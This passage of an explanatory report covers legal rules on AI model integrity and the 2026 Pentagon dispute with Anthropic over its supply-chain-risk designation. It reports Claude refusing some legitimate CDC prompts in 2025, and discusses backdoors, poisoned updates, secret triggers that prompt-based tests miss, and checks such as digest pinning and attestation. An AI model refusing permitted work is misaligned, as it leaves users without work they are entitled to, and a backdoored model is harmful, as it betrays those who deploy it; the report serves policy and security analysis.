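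Even then, Article 15 probably would not cover the tool in the rail example. The list of sensitive uses includes safety components used to manage road traffic but does not mention railways, and a tool that ranks reports for an inspector may not count as a safety component.

Article 15 also sets no detection rate. A provider can show that it vetted its sources, checked digests and logged changes to its data, but no published test can establish that its model has no backdoor. The words "where appropriate" allow for this limit, and European standards bodies are working on the technical details. Because the article refers to third parties, it does not obviously cover a change that the provider makes on purpose.

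Organisations that use a high-risk system have lighter duties. They must follow the provider's instructions, assign people to oversee the system and keep its automatic logs for at least six months. If the rail office had kept its records for only six months, it could have deleted the March records before the maintenance firm challenged the inspection order in November.

### Medical devices

American rules for medical devices are more specific. Since March 2023, section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied to new devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A company that asks the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for permission to sell such a device must submit a plan for finding and fixing security flaws after the sale. It must also supply a software bill of materials, release updates and patches, and have processes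 that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure.

The law does not mention model weights. The FDA's 2025 guidance on device security refers companies to the 2021 list of minimum elements for the bill of materials, which did not require digests. A hospital could use an inventory that met only that minimum to see which components a device should contain, but not to check whether anyone had altered them. The FDA included data poisoning among the threats that makers of AI devices should consider in a draft from January 2025.

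A change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness normally needs a new FDA review. Makers of AI devices, who often want to retrain their models, can instead ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The plan describes the intended changes, how the company will make and test them, and their risks.

Suppose a company sells software that flags collapsed lungs on chest X-rays, and wants to retrain it every year on images from new scanners. Its plan would explain where the images will come from, how accurate each new version must be and how hospitals will learn about the update. Versions that follow the plan would not need another review, but the company could not use the plan to add a different purpose, such as finding tumours.

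A hospital that knows the plan can tell whether an announced update is a kind the FDA has authorised. It still needs a digest or an attestation report to detect an unannounced change. The plan also doesn't protect the hospital if someone poisons the new X-rays, unless the company's tests happen to include the affected images.

The FDA's quality rules, which have followed the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026, require manufacturers to keep records for the lifetime of the device, with a minimum of two years from its release. Manufacturers also generally have 30 days to report a malfunction that could cause death or serious injury if it happened again. The quality records mostly cover how the company designs, makes and maintains the device, so a hospital that wants to recheck one patient's result needs its own record of the input, the software version and the output.

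These rules apply only to medical devices. A general language model that a hospital uses to search its incident reports is probably not a medical device, so the hospital has to arrange its own checks.

### Intelligence analysis

Intelligence Community Directive 203, the public standard for American intelligence analysis, is older than today's language models. It requires analysts to describe the quality and credibility of their sources, data and methods, and to explain their uncertainty. An analyst could hardly meet these requirements when using a model of unknown origin, but the directive sets no test for the model.

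The Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes some of the checks that American agencies make. The case concerns Claude, the AI model that Anthropic has supplied to intelligence and defence agencies since 2024. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, vetted Anthropic for 18 months before clearing it to support top-secret work. Each time Anthropic delivers a new Claude model, the department and outside cloud companies test it before approving it for operations. They give it prompts that imitate real tasks and compare its behaviour with baselines and with people's answers. Anthropic neither runs nor supervises these tests.

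### The Pentagon's case against Anthropic

In March 2026 the department nevertheless designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which raised the question of whether a vendor's ability to change its model is itself a threat to integrity.

The dispute began over a contract. Anthropic's terms prohibited using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, but the department wanted to allow all lawful uses. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and on 3 March Secretary of War Pete Hegseth made the formal designation.

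The security argument came from a four-page memo by Under Secretary Emil Michael, who had also been negotiating the contract. He wrote that the department would have to operate "a black box controlled by a hostile party" that could contain hidden biases or backdoors. He warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Michael also doubted that the software would keep working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in an operation abroad. Thayer's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) supports the government on similar grounds, arguing that a vendor creates operational uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of an essential tool.

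Anthropic replied that it has no access to a model after the department deploys it, so it cannot see the department's prompts, change the weights or switch the model off. It can change Claude's behaviour only by training a new model, which the department tests before replacing the old one. The ban on the two uses existed only in the contract, and Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing it.

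The government did not rebut this evidence in the California case, and its argument changed. On 17 March Michael stated that Anthropic was reasonably likely to alter or shut off Claude before or during an operation. A week later he discussed only the risk from updates, and the government's lawyers then argued that Anthropic might deliver a "poisoned" new version. They conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other black-box AI model, but said Anthropic was different because the department no longer trusted it.

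### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two laws, so Anthropic had to challenge the designation in two courts.

| | Section 3252 of the defence procurement code | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| What that person might do | Sabotage a system, maliciously add an unwanted function or otherwise subvert it | The same first two acts, extract data, or otherwise manipulate the product |
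| Court | Northern District of California | D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court |
| Ruling | Set the designation aside on 27 August 2026 | Upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that section 3252 covers covert acts and hacks, not open disagreements over contract terms. She found no basis for suspecting that Anthropic would sabotage its own model, and noted that many defence suppliers could slip an unwanted function into an update. She also found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for its public criticism.

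The D.C. Circuit reached the opposite result under the broader law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The majority noted that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped it from performing tasks for government users. The Northern District of California describes one such incident from 2025, when Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The agency was using the commercial version, and Anthropic worked with the agency to fix the problem.

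The appeal depended largely on the meaning of "manipulate". CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), a critical analysis from a technology trade association, explains that the majority took the word to mean skilfully arranging, operating or controlling something, even without a bad motive. When Anthropic argued that it had no back door or kill switch, the majority answered that the company shapes Claude's behaviour by training each new version. The majority added that the department could not use systems that stay "trapped in amber".

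Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought Congress meant the law to cover deliberate subversion by deceptive means, not a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. CCIA shares her concern that other suppliers could face the same treatment for ordinary licence terms.

The two courts disagree less about sabotage than their results suggest. Bot Mutiny reports that the D.C. Circuit wrote that it had "no quarrel" with the California court's conclusions under the narrower definition. The courts do conflict over the government's motive, because the D.C. Circuit held that the department had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its views on AI.

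### What technical checks could settle

In information security terms, a model that openly refuses a task has an availability problem. Its integrity is in doubt only if someone has changed it secretly or without permission.

For a version already in use, published methods could largely address Michael's original fear. The department could pin the digest of the version it approved and use hardware attestation to confirm that the server had loaded it. Repeated hashing could then detect later changes to the weights.

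The government has a better argument about the next version. The tests that the California court describes rely on prompts, which are unlikely to expose a backdoor with a secret trigger. Lin remarked that the government never explained in its record why testing before deployment would fail to find hidden biases, and research on backdoors offers an explanation. But this research applies to every company that sells AI models, so it cannot by itself justify excluding only Anthropic.

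Both laws allow an exclusion only if less intrusive measures are not reasonably available. Pinning, attestation and stricter tests of new versions would be obvious alternatives. Lin found nothing in the record about which alternatives the department had considered. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could choose "a clean break" over the delay and expense of examining every possible use of Claude.

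On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Clearinghouse's case summary, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, listed the case as ongoing in November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to take it because in three major cases since 2018 the court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive. The designation under the broader law remains in force unless a court overturns the September ruling.
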